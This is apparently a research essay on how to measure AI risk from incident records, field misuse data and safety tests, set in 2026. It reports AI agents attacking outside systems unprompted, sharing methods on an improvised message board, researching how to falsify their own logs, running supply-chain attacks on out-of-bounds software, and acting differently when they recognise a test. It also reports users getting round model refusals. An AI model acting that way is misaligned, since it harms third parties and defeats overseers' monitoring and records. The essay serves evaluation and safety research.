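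AISI's overall rate of 8 percent is nearly 2,000 times Anthropic's, which is six in 141,006 runs, or 0.004 percent. OpenAI's rate is perhaps 1 to 4 percent, based on 700 attackers among the tens of thousands of agents that METR reports the company launched. These differences are weak evidence of which company's models are safer. AISI gave every agent an open connection, while Anthropic does not say how many of its runs had one. If only 600 did, the rate among those runs would be 1 percent. AISI also counted attempts, whereas Anthropic counted only successful break-ins.

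### How far could these events have gone?

In tests run by three organisations, models from two developers attacked outsiders on real systems without being instructed to. AISI wrote that it had never before seen an agent try to manipulate real people in this way. Before July 2026, a sceptic could reasonably have regarded such attacks as a laboratory curiosity, but that position is no longer tenable.

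It is much harder to say how close any of these events came to a catastrophe, meaning more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over a billion dollars in damage. The three disclosures describe stolen credentials, some exposed data and a great deal of work for security staff. The absence of worse harm is only slight evidence about the probability of escalation. Three such events would pass without a catastrophe 73 percent of the time if each had a one in ten chance of becoming one, and almost always if the chance were one in a million. The likelihood ratio between the two figures is about 1.4 in favor of the lower one, so anyone who found them equally plausible beforehand should still find both quite plausible.

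An analyst could measure some of the links needed to score the Hugging Face attack the way the NRC would score a power failure. OpenAI has in effect begun to do this. It ran its current monitoring system on records from the incident and found that it would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. It also built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure, and found that the tendency can drop more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. Both results come from the company that had the incident, and OpenAI improved the monitor knowing what it needed to catch. Even so, they are estimates of how well particular protections work, which precursor analysis requires.

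The later links are harder to measure. Nobody has tested what the same agents would have done with access to a power grid or a hospital network, or whether they would have continued if it meant hurting people. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to ask whether an agent would have been willing to do worse under different circumstances. Investigators could try to answer this by rerunning the agents in a sealed copy of the environment with more dangerous targets, but an agent that recognised the copy as a test might behave differently than it would in a real attack.

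Multiplying the probabilities of the links together is also risky, because the links may not be independent. If three protections each fail one time in ten, independently, all three fail together one time in 1,000. But if an agent that can get past the first can usually get past the others too, the figure is closer to one in ten. Nuclear analysts also worry about common causes that disable several protections together, but AI agents, unlike generators, can share what they learn about getting past a protection. At OpenAI, one agent's discovery became available to hundreds of others through the message board.

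The best evidence that small AI incidents can grow comes from the weeks before the attack. The agents' first improvised message appeared on 12 May, during training. An internal team noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who handled a security incident in early July did not know what these signs meant. They closed some security holes, rebuilt the affected service and restarted the tests. The rebuild happened to wipe the agents' message board, but by 8 July they had a new one, and three days later they were inside Hugging Face's systems.

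This was a precursor in the NRC's sense because the same mechanism caused both the small event and the large one. It is a better argument for studying near misses than any general ratio, but it is still one case, and it ended with a data breach. One of METR's investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot" that might be the last. The record supports calling it a major warning shot. The suggestion that it might be the last is a forecast about how quickly agents will become more capable or harder to observe, and past incidents can't settle that.

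### Why the count can rise or fall by itself

The number of incidents in a record is the product of four things:

recorded incidents = uses × incidents per use × share detected × share disclosed

If use triples and detection doubles, the number of recorded incidents grows sixfold even though the systems are as safe as before. The second factor is the one that matters here, but an analyst needs the other three to calculate it, and public databases provide none of those three.

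Detection was poor in 2026. Anthropic's earliest incidents dated from April, but the company found them only in July, after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. Its models had broken into three organisations, and the two it could contact had not noticed. The cluster of reports that summer may therefore partly reflect increased searching. AISI has since begun to audit its earlier tests too, and any further cases it finds will add to the record for a period that had seemed to have few incidents.

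Disclosure depends heavily on the developers. OpenAI set the dates that METR and Redwood could examine, which excluded the earlier incidents in training and the later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure. It could also remove non-public information from their report. METR states that nothing important to its conclusions was removed, apart from exceptions noted in the report. It also admits that, while editing, it considered that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators. Without these terms there might have been no outside report, but a record built this way will tend to contain the incidents that companies are willing to have examined.

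Unlike a failed pump in a nuclear plant, an AI agent can also tamper with the incident record. The agents at OpenAI researched ways to falsify the logs of their own actions because they expected an automated scorer to read them. METR found small falsifications in about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated. If agents became better at falsifying records, the most important incidents could be the most likely to go missing.

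Honest observers can count incidents very differently. Anthropic's six runs count as three incidents. AISI lists 19 unsanctioned actions but treats them as one incident, because most came from a single sustained line of activity. The announcement of California's November recommendations refers to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped test environments and attacked outside platforms. All of these counts could be right, but nobody can add them together or compare one year with the next without first choosing a unit to count.

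After the summer, AISI tightened its controls on internet access and began to add live monitoring. OpenAI started to require monitoring of its agents' reasoning in many more tests, and began training models to stop when a task is impossible. Some tests and training runs were paused altogether. These were sensible responses, but AISI's 8 percent comes from a set-up that it no longer intends to use, so the count has to restart from zero, as it does after a program is repaired.

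A lower count next year would be weak evidence that the repairs had worked. If the true rate stayed at four incidents a year, about 24 percent of years would still have two or fewer by chance. Companies also tend to make repairs after unusually bad periods, which are likely to be followed by better ones with or without repairs. Even the NRC, which can track a slowly changing fleet of reactors over decades, found no significant trend in the overall rate of precursors from 2015 to 2024.

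Developers could avoid part of this problem by keeping the old conditions as a fixed test. They would run each new model on the same impossible tasks, in a sealed network that only appears to lead to the internet, and count how often it tries to get out. OpenAI's new test of whether models compromise infrastructure could serve this purpose, since it has a known number of runs and OpenAI can repeat it under the same conditions. But OpenAI is training its models against the specific behaviours that contributed to the incident, so a later model might do well because it has become more cautious in general, or only because it has learned to avoid this particular kind of mistake.

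## What does misuse seen in the field show?

In the 2026 incidents, AI agents attacked outsiders although nobody had told them to. Many of the scenarios that worry governments instead begin with a person who wants to do harm and asks a model for help. Some people have already tried this, and evidence of their attempts, called field misuse data, avoids the artificial conditions of an uplift trial but lacks a control group.

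### How a case comes to light

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can examine what people send to it. Automated filters called classifiers flag or block dangerous requests. Investigators look into some of the flagged accounts and search for others run by the same people. The developer bans the accounts it finds and publishes a selection of cases. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, from dating scams to software for missiles.

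In May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application about a mosquito-borne virus. Anthropic's investigators followed up and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where the company does not offer it.

Cases drop out at every stage of this process. A classifier may miss them, investigators may not get to them, and the company may decide not to publish them. Anthropic writes that its published cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it has found. Published cases can therefore show that a kind of misuse happens, but not how common it is.

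Some misuse is also hard to recognise from individual conversations. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian user who was building spyware, but the safeguards worked less consistently when the user split the job into small tasks. A studio in China used more than 4,700 AI personas to talk to at least 25,000 people on dating apps in two weeks. Its instructions to the model looked like ordinary role-play, and no single exchange revealed the fraud.

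### An espionage campaign run largely by a model

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes suspicious activity that the company noticed in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a group it named GTG-1002. The attackers used Claude Code, a tool that lets the model write and run programs, against about 30 technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025) reports that some of the attacks succeeded and that Anthropic banned the accounts.

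MITRE, a non-profit that keeps a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods, lists finding weaknesses, breaking in, collecting passwords and extracting data among the tasks the model carried out. *Inside the First AI-Driven Cyber Espionage Campaign* (Underhill, 2025) puts the AI's share of the intrusion work at up to 90 percent.

That percentage measures labour, not uplift. If a team hands 90 percent of its work to a model and the remaining 10 percent takes as long as before, the team can attack at most ten times as many targets. That does not mean any particular target was safe before. Spies broke into companies and ministries long before language models, and a well-funded group might have reached the same 30 targets with more staff or more time.

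Anthropic is also the main source on how much its own product did, and the press reports largely repeat its account, so they don't independently confirm it. The attribution varies in strength too. Underhill describes a Chinese state-sponsored group, while MITRE writes only of a "likely China nexus" actor. Without the number of successful break-ins, outsiders can't compare the success rate with that of ordinary espionage.

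Jack Hughes, Ben Collier and Daniel Thomas studied more than 100 million posts on underground cybercrime forums. They found that criminals were experimenting widely with AI but struggling to benefit much from it, according to Rediff's *Why AI Hasn't Revolutionised Cybercrime Yet* (2026). Coding assistants were most useful to people who were already skilled. CoinGeek reports that the main uses were writing spam and generating nude images.

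Anthropic claimed in September 2026 that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers, which appears to contradict the forum study. Both could be right about the people they observed. The forum study describes early and fairly typical use, whereas Anthropic selected its most notable cases from a later period, when models could do more on their own. Skilled criminals may also be less likely to discuss their methods on a forum.

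### What former Boko Haram members described

Antonia Juelich, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, held 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, a jihadist movement in Nigeria, and published the results in July 2026. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, they told her that both main factions used several chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek, to identify captured weapons, improve explosives, plan attacks and review them afterwards. Each faction had a special unit that put questions to the models and passed the answers on. When a model refused, trained members tried to get round the refusal or asked foreign jihadists for help.

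In one episode, a trench stopped fighters on motorcycles from reaching a military base. A former commander said the group had seen a film in which motorcycles jumped over gaps, and asked AI how to do it. The Indian Express' *How terrorist groups are using AI to gain an edge in battle* reports that mechanics modified the motorcycles, riders practised, and the group eventually attacked successfully. According to The Decoder, eighteen fighters died in training and eight made the jump.

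The whole sequence from question to attack is visible here, which is rare, but the model's contribution is much less clear. Stunt riders learned to jump motorcycles without chatbots, and eighteen deaths suggest that the advice left much to trial and error. Another former fighter said that the group once sent 200 men into an attack and lost 60, then learned with the help of AI that sending 20 sometimes makes more sense. After such losses, a commander might well have tried smaller units without AI.

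Juelich doesn't claim that she measured how much AI improved the group's abilities, or that AI enabled attacks the group couldn't otherwise have carried out. Her interviews depend on memory and on which former members were willing to talk. Some of them may also have overstated how much AI helped. One told her that the group had received an answer on everything, according to Modern Ghana's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror*.

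Meta objected that the research concerned older models. The methods described generally date from no later than the end of 2024, so Meta has a point about the safeguards, but models have also become much more capable since then. Google said its experts had reviewed the work and found the responses neither specific nor detailed enough to result in misuse. This objection is harder to assess from outside. A vague answer that would be useless to a beginner might be enough for an experienced bomb-maker who is missing one fact, and Google has an interest in reaching that conclusion.

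Even allowing for a lot of misremembering and exaggeration, the study is good evidence that an organised armed group used commercial models repeatedly and kept going after refusals. It is weak evidence about mass-casualty weapons. Some former members said the group had considered such weapons, but Juelich describes the group's use of AI as conventional. Graig Klein, a terrorism specialist at Leiden University quoted in Modern Ghana, expects AI to make such groups better at what they already do and thinks new types of attack are less likely.

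### Five biology cases

Anthropic's September report also describes five cases of biological research that could support weapons development. Anthropic writes that, to its knowledge, no private company had previously published such evidence from its own platform.

| Research | What Claude contributed | Effect of the biology classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Making chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity | Later editorial help with the research papers | Blocked the original grant application |
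| Adaptation of bird flu to mammals | Help with study design, data analysis and writing, over several weeks | Confined the work to Anthropic's weakest class of models |
| How orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, evade immunity | A complete grant application in about an hour | Did not block it |
| Venom molecules with painkilling or paralysing effects | Help with a catalogue and design software | Largely did not interfere |
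| Computer redesign of toxins | Help with the research and its progress reports | Largely did not interfere |

The press described these cases in stronger terms than the company did. The New York Times headline *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (2026) includes the word "possible", but "blocked" applies to only some of the cases in the table. Anthropic says the people involved are working scientists and does not claim they intended harm. The same experiments can help researchers develop a vaccine or recognise a dangerous natural strain.

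These cases could still be harmful. The chikungunya work was planned for a military research institute, and the fifth researcher told Claude to keep descriptions of the toxins vague in official reports. Sophisticated weapons programmes can look like ordinary science even to their own staff. Anthropic gives the example of the Soviet Biopreparat programme, where most of the thousands of researchers believed their work was basic or defensive.

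None of the five cases is publicly known to have led to an injury or a weapon. Claude's help seems to have been modest. Anthropic judged the model's contribution to the bird flu project to be mainly clerical, and a grant application written in an hour saves a scientist time but does none of the laboratory work. The users were trained researchers, some with access to high-containment laboratories, and most could probably have continued without Claude. The cases are better evidence of who wants to use frontier models, and how hard they will try to get access, than of how much danger the models have added.

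### How detection shapes the numbers

Anthropic also analysed 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 67.3 percent used AI to write malware, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). The share that Anthropic classed as medium risk or higher rose from 33 to 56 percent over the period, AI Productivity reports.

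With this many accounts, a rise of that size is very unlikely to be chance. But a change in detection could produce it too. Let h be the true share of higher-risk accounts among all the misusers, and let k be how many times as likely a higher-risk account is to enter the dataset as a lower-risk one. The share of higher-risk accounts in the dataset is then

kh / (kh + 1 − h)

Suppose h stays at 33 percent all year. If k rises from 1 to 2.6, the share in the dataset rises from 33 to 56 percent without any change in the attackers. k could rise if investigators got better at finding serious operations or concentrated on them. The dataset also includes only the 832 accounts that Anthropic had enough detail to assess thoroughly, and a long, serious operation probably leaves more detail than a few clumsy requests. Still, k would have to change a lot to explain the whole increase, so part of it is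 probably real.

Accounts are also an awkward unit because they don't correspond to people one to one, so a company that bans 100 accounts may have stopped ten people or a thousand. One spyware developer used accounts in 16 separate organisations. In the orthopoxvirus case, a single account served more than a dozen unrelated customers. Boko Haram's units asked questions on behalf of many fighters, and DW reports that researchers watching extremist channels on Telegram saw people sharing the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions.

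### Models that leave no record

Detection depends on access to the conversation. Anyone can download an open-weight model, whose developer has published its weights, and run it on a private computer. The developer then has no logs to search and no account to ban.

Anthropic's own cases show users moving toward models that Anthropic cannot monitor. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a surveillance platform covering roughly 25 million SIM cards, but the finished system runs on a local model, so banning the consultant did not shut it down. A Chinese researcher who was building software for attacks on air defences ran a private model alongside Claude. The platform in the chikungunya case sent sensitive questions to other companies' more permissive models. Those companies may have logs, but Anthropic cannot see them.

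This makes a falling count hard to interpret. Suppose there are 100 serious attempts a year, 80 of which use models that a developer can monitor, and developers detect and report half of those 80, or 40 cases. If stricter safeguards then drive half of the 80 to private models, developers will report only 20 cases, even though there are still 100 attempts. The attempts may be less dangerous if the private models are weaker, which would be a real gain, but the count would not measure it.

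Some use of commercial models is nearly as hard to see. Some customers' agreements mean that no record of their conversations is kept, and users of the chikungunya platform continued to reach Claude under such an agreement after the bans. Anthropic wants at least basic data retention for advanced biology. That would help investigators, but it would reduce confidentiality for legitimate users with good reasons to want it, such as companies with unpublished research.

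### What would have happened without the ban?

Some patients leave a drug trial before investigators learn whether they live or die. Statisticians call these patients' results censored and can often adjust for them if the patients who leave face much the same risk as those who stay. When an AI developer bans a user, observation also ends early, but developers deliberately ban the users who look most dangerous. A lack of incidents among the remaining users is therefore very weak evidence about what the banned users would have done.

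Two probabilities would be needed to judge the harm that a ban prevented. Let p₁ be the chance that a group succeeds if it keeps its access, and p₀ the chance that it succeeds after losing it, using whatever else it can find. The ban reduces the chance of harm by

p₁ − p₀

The ban prevents anyone from observing p₁. Investigators could learn something about p₀ by following what banned groups do next, although groups are hard to follow once they have left the platform.

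The few known cases suggest that p₀ is often not much lower. The operator of the chikungunya platform regained access within days, and the research continued. In northern Yemen, a group used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out why. Anthropic banned the group, but by then it had built simulation software that worked without Claude. These cases may be unrepresentative, because a group that gives up after a ban leaves no further activity to detect.

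### Cyberattacks are common and biological attacks are not

Cybercrime happens often enough for analysts to follow trends. If a company found 400 comparable cases one year and 800 the next, chance variation of about 20 cases either way could not explain the increase. Victims and security companies also keep their own records. In July 2026, Microsoft published a report on hotel Wi-Fi attacks that used the same method as a Russian group described in Anthropic's September report. Microsoft's report is independent evidence that attacks of this kind took place, but it does not establish how much AI helped.

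As of October 2026, no mass-casualty biological attack carried out with the help of AI is publicly known. The best-known attempt by a private group at a mass-casualty biological attack came in the early 1990s, when Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, tried to use botulinum toxin and anthrax. The cult had money and trained scientists, but its biological attacks caused no known deaths, though it did kill people with sarin, a chemical weapon.

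Attempts are so rare that years without one are weak evidence here too. If a serious attempt comes once a decade on average and AI doubles the rate, the chance of seeing none in five years falls only from 61 to 37 percent, a likelihood ratio of about 1.6. Researchers would also need to learn of failed attempts, which the people responsible have strong reasons to hide.

A rise in AI-written malware is also poor evidence of a rise in attempts to make a pandemic virus. A model can carry out most of a computer intrusion by itself, but it cannot do laboratory work alone. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) points out that knowledge has rarely been the only obstacle to catastrophic terrorism. Groups that depend on local people for recruits and money risk losing that support if they kill indiscriminately.

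### Better field data

The simplest improvement would be for developers to publish how many accounts were active and how many they examined, along with the number they banned. They could also have reviewers check a random sample of conversations, including ones that no classifier flagged, to estimate how much misuse the classifiers miss. Random sampling would work for spam or malware. But if one conversation in ten million involved a serious attempt to develop a biological weapon, a random sample of 100,000 would have only about a 1 percent chance of including one.

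To study rare misuse, a developer can choose a group of users in advance and look at everything they do. Anthropic partly did this by examining 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions. It found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science and some with notable dual-use potential. This is more informative than five selected cases because it includes the harmless work as well. It would have been more informative still if Anthropic had reported how many of the efforts had notable dual-use potential.

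Developers also need to agree on what to count. In cybersecurity they can use MITRE's catalogue of attack methods. Anthropic used it to classify its 832 accounts and published some of the results in Verizon's annual report on data breaches. Biology is harder because the same experiment can be defensive or offensive. None of the five biology cases would count if proof of intent were required, but several would if dangerous research were enough.

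Outsiders can do little to check these judgements. Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions, countries and some of the biological agents, partly to protect scientists who may have done nothing wrong. This is reasonable, but it prevents independent researchers from finding out what happened next. Anthropic did share its findings on the chikungunya platform with government authorities and the other AI companies affected. Police or intelligence agencies could investigate further and report back, even confidentially, on whether a banned group had materials, whether it continued its work, and whether the model's advice was useful.

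Independent investigations such as Juelich's could help to estimate how many cases developers miss. Ecologists use a similar method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They mark some, release them, and see what share of a second catch has marks. If outside researchers identified 20 armed groups that had used a company's model, and the company had already banned five of them, its detection rate would be about 25 percent. If it had banned 40 groups overall, the total number using the model would be around 160, though with such small numbers it could plausibly be from 80 to 460. The method assumes that the company is as likely to detect the groups researchers know about as the rest. Companies would also have to compare their ban lists with researchers' findings, perhaps through a trusted intermediary who could protect the people interviewed.

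## Can one intermediate measure be checked against another?

Researchers can't compare a model's test score with the number of catastrophes it causes, but they can compare it with more concrete outcomes, such as whether people do better work with the model or whether the model attacks outsiders when it has a real internet connection. If scores predicted these intermediate outcomes well, we would at least know that the early part of the chain from test score to catastrophe holds. This comparison requires both measurements on the same models, which few studies have made.

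### From test scores to people

In biology, knowledge tests and the largest laboratory trial seem to disagree. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology announced in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that the most advanced systems were outperforming PhD-level researchers on knowledge tests in biology and chemistry. But in the laboratory trial, novices with models did no better on the core tasks than novices without them. The department also said that AI was helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work previously out of their reach, a stronger claim than the trial supports.

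Only nine people finished the core tasks, so the trial is poorly suited to validating other measures. Medical trials are better suited because far more people can attempt the task. Models such as GPT-4o get near-perfect results on medical knowledge tests, according to heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*. Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford tested whether the public can draw on this knowledge, in a randomised trial with 1,298 participants and ten medical scenarios. Participants had to say what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek, using either one of three language models or whatever they would normally use.

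Working alone, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5 percent. *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* summarises the results as showing that these users were worse than the control group at naming a relevant condition and no better at choosing the right level of care. Some users left out important symptoms, and others had trouble using the models' suggestions. Bean and colleagues also tried simulated patients, but neither those conversations nor the exam scores predicted the failures with real users.

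Inexperience is only part of the explanation. *Exploring patient trust* also describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which access to a model did not significantly improve the diagnostic reasoning of 50 physicians, although the model did well by itself.

These trials show that a model can score highly without measurably helping its users. Scores might still predict misuse, since a would-be attacker can spend months learning to question a model properly. The trials compare having a model with not having one, so to validate the score as a surrogate, researchers would have to repeat the trial with successive models and see whether the benefit grows with the score.

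METR has come closest to checking one intermediate measure against another, in a study of programmers. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Joel Becker and colleagues recruited 16 developers to do 246 tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI (95 percent interval 2 to 39 percent), but the developers estimated afterwards that AI had cut their time by 20 percent, as Simon Willison's weblog reports.

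Coding benchmarks at the time suggested much better results. Part of the gap may come from how benchmarks decide that a task is done. The popular benchmark SWE-Bench accepts a repair if the software then passes automatic checks. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that the software's maintainers would reject half of the repairs that pass.

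METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports these changes in the time a task took:

| Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning developers, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

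Benchmark scores rose between the trials, and the estimated effect of AI on returning developers changed from a slowdown to a speedup, which is what we would expect if the scores predict usefulness. But both confidence intervals from the later trial include zero, and METR considers the data unreliable. Between 30 and 50 percent of developers said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one finished none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made refusals more common. METR suspects the true speedup is larger than its estimate.

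In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), the outside analyst TFD estimated that AI sped developers up by 6 percent overall and by 12 percent on tasks they had expected it to shorten substantially. If developers withheld mostly tasks of that kind from the experiment, the overall figure is too low.

As models become more useful, fewer people are willing to work without them, which makes validation difficult. The harder measure loses its control group just as the scores reach the range that matters. Biology trials are less affected because they can hire novices who have no established way of working with AI.

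### From simulated attacks to real ones

Other tests try to predict what a model will do by itself. The easiest to run describe a situation and ask the model how it would act. In *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) give the example of telling a model that its developer will replace it tomorrow and asking whether it would secretly copy itself. An agent working inside the company would get that news in an email among unrelated messages. It would have to notice the email and work out what it meant, and it could do far more than answer yes or no. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young describe their evidence as preliminary and consider it an open question whether such answers predict actions, but the burden of proof should fall on whoever claims that they do.

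A simulation is closer to the real situation because the agent can act. In September 2026 the UK's AISI published results from simulated security tests in which some targets were out of bounds. GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack on out-of-bounds software in 29.2 percent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 percent and the older GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Supply-chain attacks plant malicious code in software that other people will install. Astra often asked for permission, and an automated reply told it to use its judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. It still occasionally completed such attacks after AISI rewrote the instructions to list exactly what was in scope.

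Only Sol has a live rate to compare with its simulated rate. In the July tests where agents had open internet access, AISI recorded unsanctioned actions in one of Sol's 35 runs, or 2.9 percent. The 95 percent interval is 0.1 to 15 percent, so the live result is consistent with the simulated rate of 6.3 percent, but also with many other rates. The live rate also includes attempts, whereas the simulated rate counts only completed attacks. The live events happened before the simulation, so the simulation did not predict them.

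The labels "live" and "simulated" describe the network, not what the model believed about it. AISI says the main limitation of its simulations is that Astra may have noticed signs that the environment was artificial and behaved differently. AISI also could not be certain when the agents in the live runs understood that their actions were real. An agent that mistakes the real internet for an exercise and one that recognizes a simulation may both be acting on the belief that their actions are not real.

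A direct check would be easy to design. To have the usual 80 percent chance of detecting a difference as large as that between 29.2 and 6.3 percent, AISI would need only about 40 live runs of each model. But if the simulation is accurate, around 12 of Astra's 40 runs would end in a successful attack on somebody's software. AISI has since tightened its controls on internet access. As with smallpox, though on a smaller scale, better containment will leave it with less evidence about whether its simulations are right.

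Different simulations rank the same two models in opposite orders. OpenAI reports that Astra stays within its authorised scope better than Sol, citing among other evidence a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes OpenAI's figures for going beyond the authorised target, which are 48 percent for Sol and 0 percent for Astra. Both organisations could be right, because a model may respect its limits in routine work and ignore them in a difficult hacking challenge. But then neither result measures how well the model stays in scope in general, and someone choosing between the models would have to know which simulation resembles the intended use.

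Simulations that test what a model can do, rather than what it is inclined to do, have a similar gap. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, took over a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run, while Sol failed every time. The task was easier because the network had no security staff to notice an intruder, one of the standard Windows protections was off, and a faulty router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. But the network also lacked the careless users and forgotten old machines that help attackers in real companies. Nobody knows which differences matter more, so the result can't be corrected for them, even roughly. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned against taking it as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

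### A forecast checked after release

The best validation so far concerns much milder misbehaviour. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI took real conversations with an older model, removed its last reply from each, and had the unreleased model write a new one. An automated grader then counted the replies that were deceptive or otherwise broke the rules. After release, they ran the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compared the rates. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

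Across 60 pairs of predicted and actual rates, the correlation was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. However, some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others, so a forecast that only preserved this order would also correlate well. The researchers compared their simulation with one such forecast, which assumed that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as the model before it. On their main statistical measure, the simulation did no better overall.

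The simulation was more useful for large changes. When the rate of a misbehaviour rose by at least half or fell by at least a third, the simulation got the direction right 84 percent of the time. In the categories where the researchers could compare it with OpenAI's standard test of difficult prompts, the simulation was right 92 percent of the time and the standard test 54 percent. The standard test was hardly better than guessing, yet developers publish results of this kind as evidence of safety.

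The simulation may work better partly because it doesn't look like a test. When the researchers asked a model to sort transcripts into tests and real use, it labelled as tests at least 98.9 percent of the transcripts from each kind of traditional test, but only 5.4 percent of those from real use. The rate for simulated conversations was close to the rate for real ones.

Some predictions were also far off. GPT-5.4 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The simulation predicted this in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations, but the actual figure was 35.2, or 21 times as many. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between their software and the version users had, which they say they have since addressed.

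The same grader judged both sides of every comparison. If a model deceived its users in a way the grader could not recognise, the predicted and observed rates would agree because both would be close to zero. Like any random sample of conversations, the simulation will also usually miss very rare failures.

The study is valuable because OpenAI fixed its GPT-5.4 predictions before looking at the outcomes, so they could have been proved wrong, though it had updated the method after the release. Outsiders can do a rougher version. When Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with a public collection of old chats, the average error grew from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Nobody appears to have published a comparable check for dangerous abilities, predicting uplift or attacks.

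### Why a good test can look useless

If developers published test scores and harm rates for every release and the two turned out to be unrelated, the test could still be valid. Doctors give the strongest drugs to the sickest patients, so a naive comparison can make a good drug look deadly, a problem epidemiologists call confounding by indication. The same mechanism makes dangerous AI models look safe when developers put the strongest safeguards on the models that test as most dangerous.

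In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that, after internal tests, it could not rule out that Astra had the highest level of hacking ability in its safety policy. It later concluded that Astra had reached that level. OpenAI also set out the stronger safeguards such a model requires. If those safeguards work, Astra may cause less harm in use than a weaker model with looser ones.

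The following table uses invented data for five models with equal numbers of users. The test is perfect, meaning that without safeguards, each model's number of harmful incidents would equal its score.

| Invented model | Danger score | Incidents without safeguards | Share prevented by safeguards | Incidents observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 | 0% | 20 |
| B | 40 | 40 | 50% | 20 |
| C | 60 | 60 | 70% | 18 |
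| D | 80 | 80 | 80% | 16 |
| E | 100 | 100 | 90% | 10 |

An outsider sees only the scores and the observed incidents. Their correlation is about −0.9, so the most dangerous model appears to be the safest, and the perfect test seems misleading.

The remedy is to record what the safeguards did. Dividing the observed incidents by the share that safeguards let through recovers the true figures. For model E, this is 10 / 0.10 = 100. But when safeguards are strong, a small error in the estimated share changes the result a lot. If they prevented 95 percent of incidents rather than 90, the true figure for E would be 200. The estimate would also come from a test, whose accuracy somebody would have to check.

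Every high-scoring model in the table also has strong safeguards. With real data like these, an analyst would have no high-scoring model with weak safeguards for comparison, and could not tell whether the test was bad or the safeguards were good. Open-weight models could provide that comparison, since users can remove their safeguards, but their developers have no logs in which to count incidents. For spam or petty fraud, a developer could apply a new filter to a randomly chosen half of its users and compare the two halves after a month, but nobody should run that experiment on help with biological weapons.

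This is also why a score alone cannot meet Prentice's criterion, though a score combined with a good description of the safeguards might.

Other biases can make a test look more valid than it is. Newer models have higher scores and usually more users, so raw incident counts would rise with scores even if the test measured nothing relevant. Counting incidents per use removes that effect, but what people use the model for still matters. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) shows that two systems with similar scores can differ about tenfold in implied risk after accounting for how often dangerous requests occur in real use.

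### What a validation dataset would need

In *Validating Claims About AI*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) ask whether a test correlates with an accepted standard and whether it generalises to other settings. Answering both questions for a danger score would require a dataset in which each row describes one model in one setting. Each row would give a score fixed before release, the safeguards and their measured failure rate, the amount of use, and a harder outcome counted by people who didn't know the score. The dataset would also have to include models that developers withheld, with outcomes from sealed tests. Otherwise it would leave out the models that looked most dangerous. Researchers should set aside some releases to test the predictions.

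The number of rows is a serious obstacle. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true correlation r, an analyst needs approximately

n = (2.8 / artanh r)² + 3

This comes to 14 models if r is 0.7 and 29 if r is 0.5. With five models, as in the invented table, even an observed correlation of 0.85 could easily be due to chance. If someone ran a laboratory trial of three models every six months, it would take five trials to reach 14, and developers might well have abandoned the original test by then. Models from the same developer also resemble each other, so 14 is an optimistic estimate.

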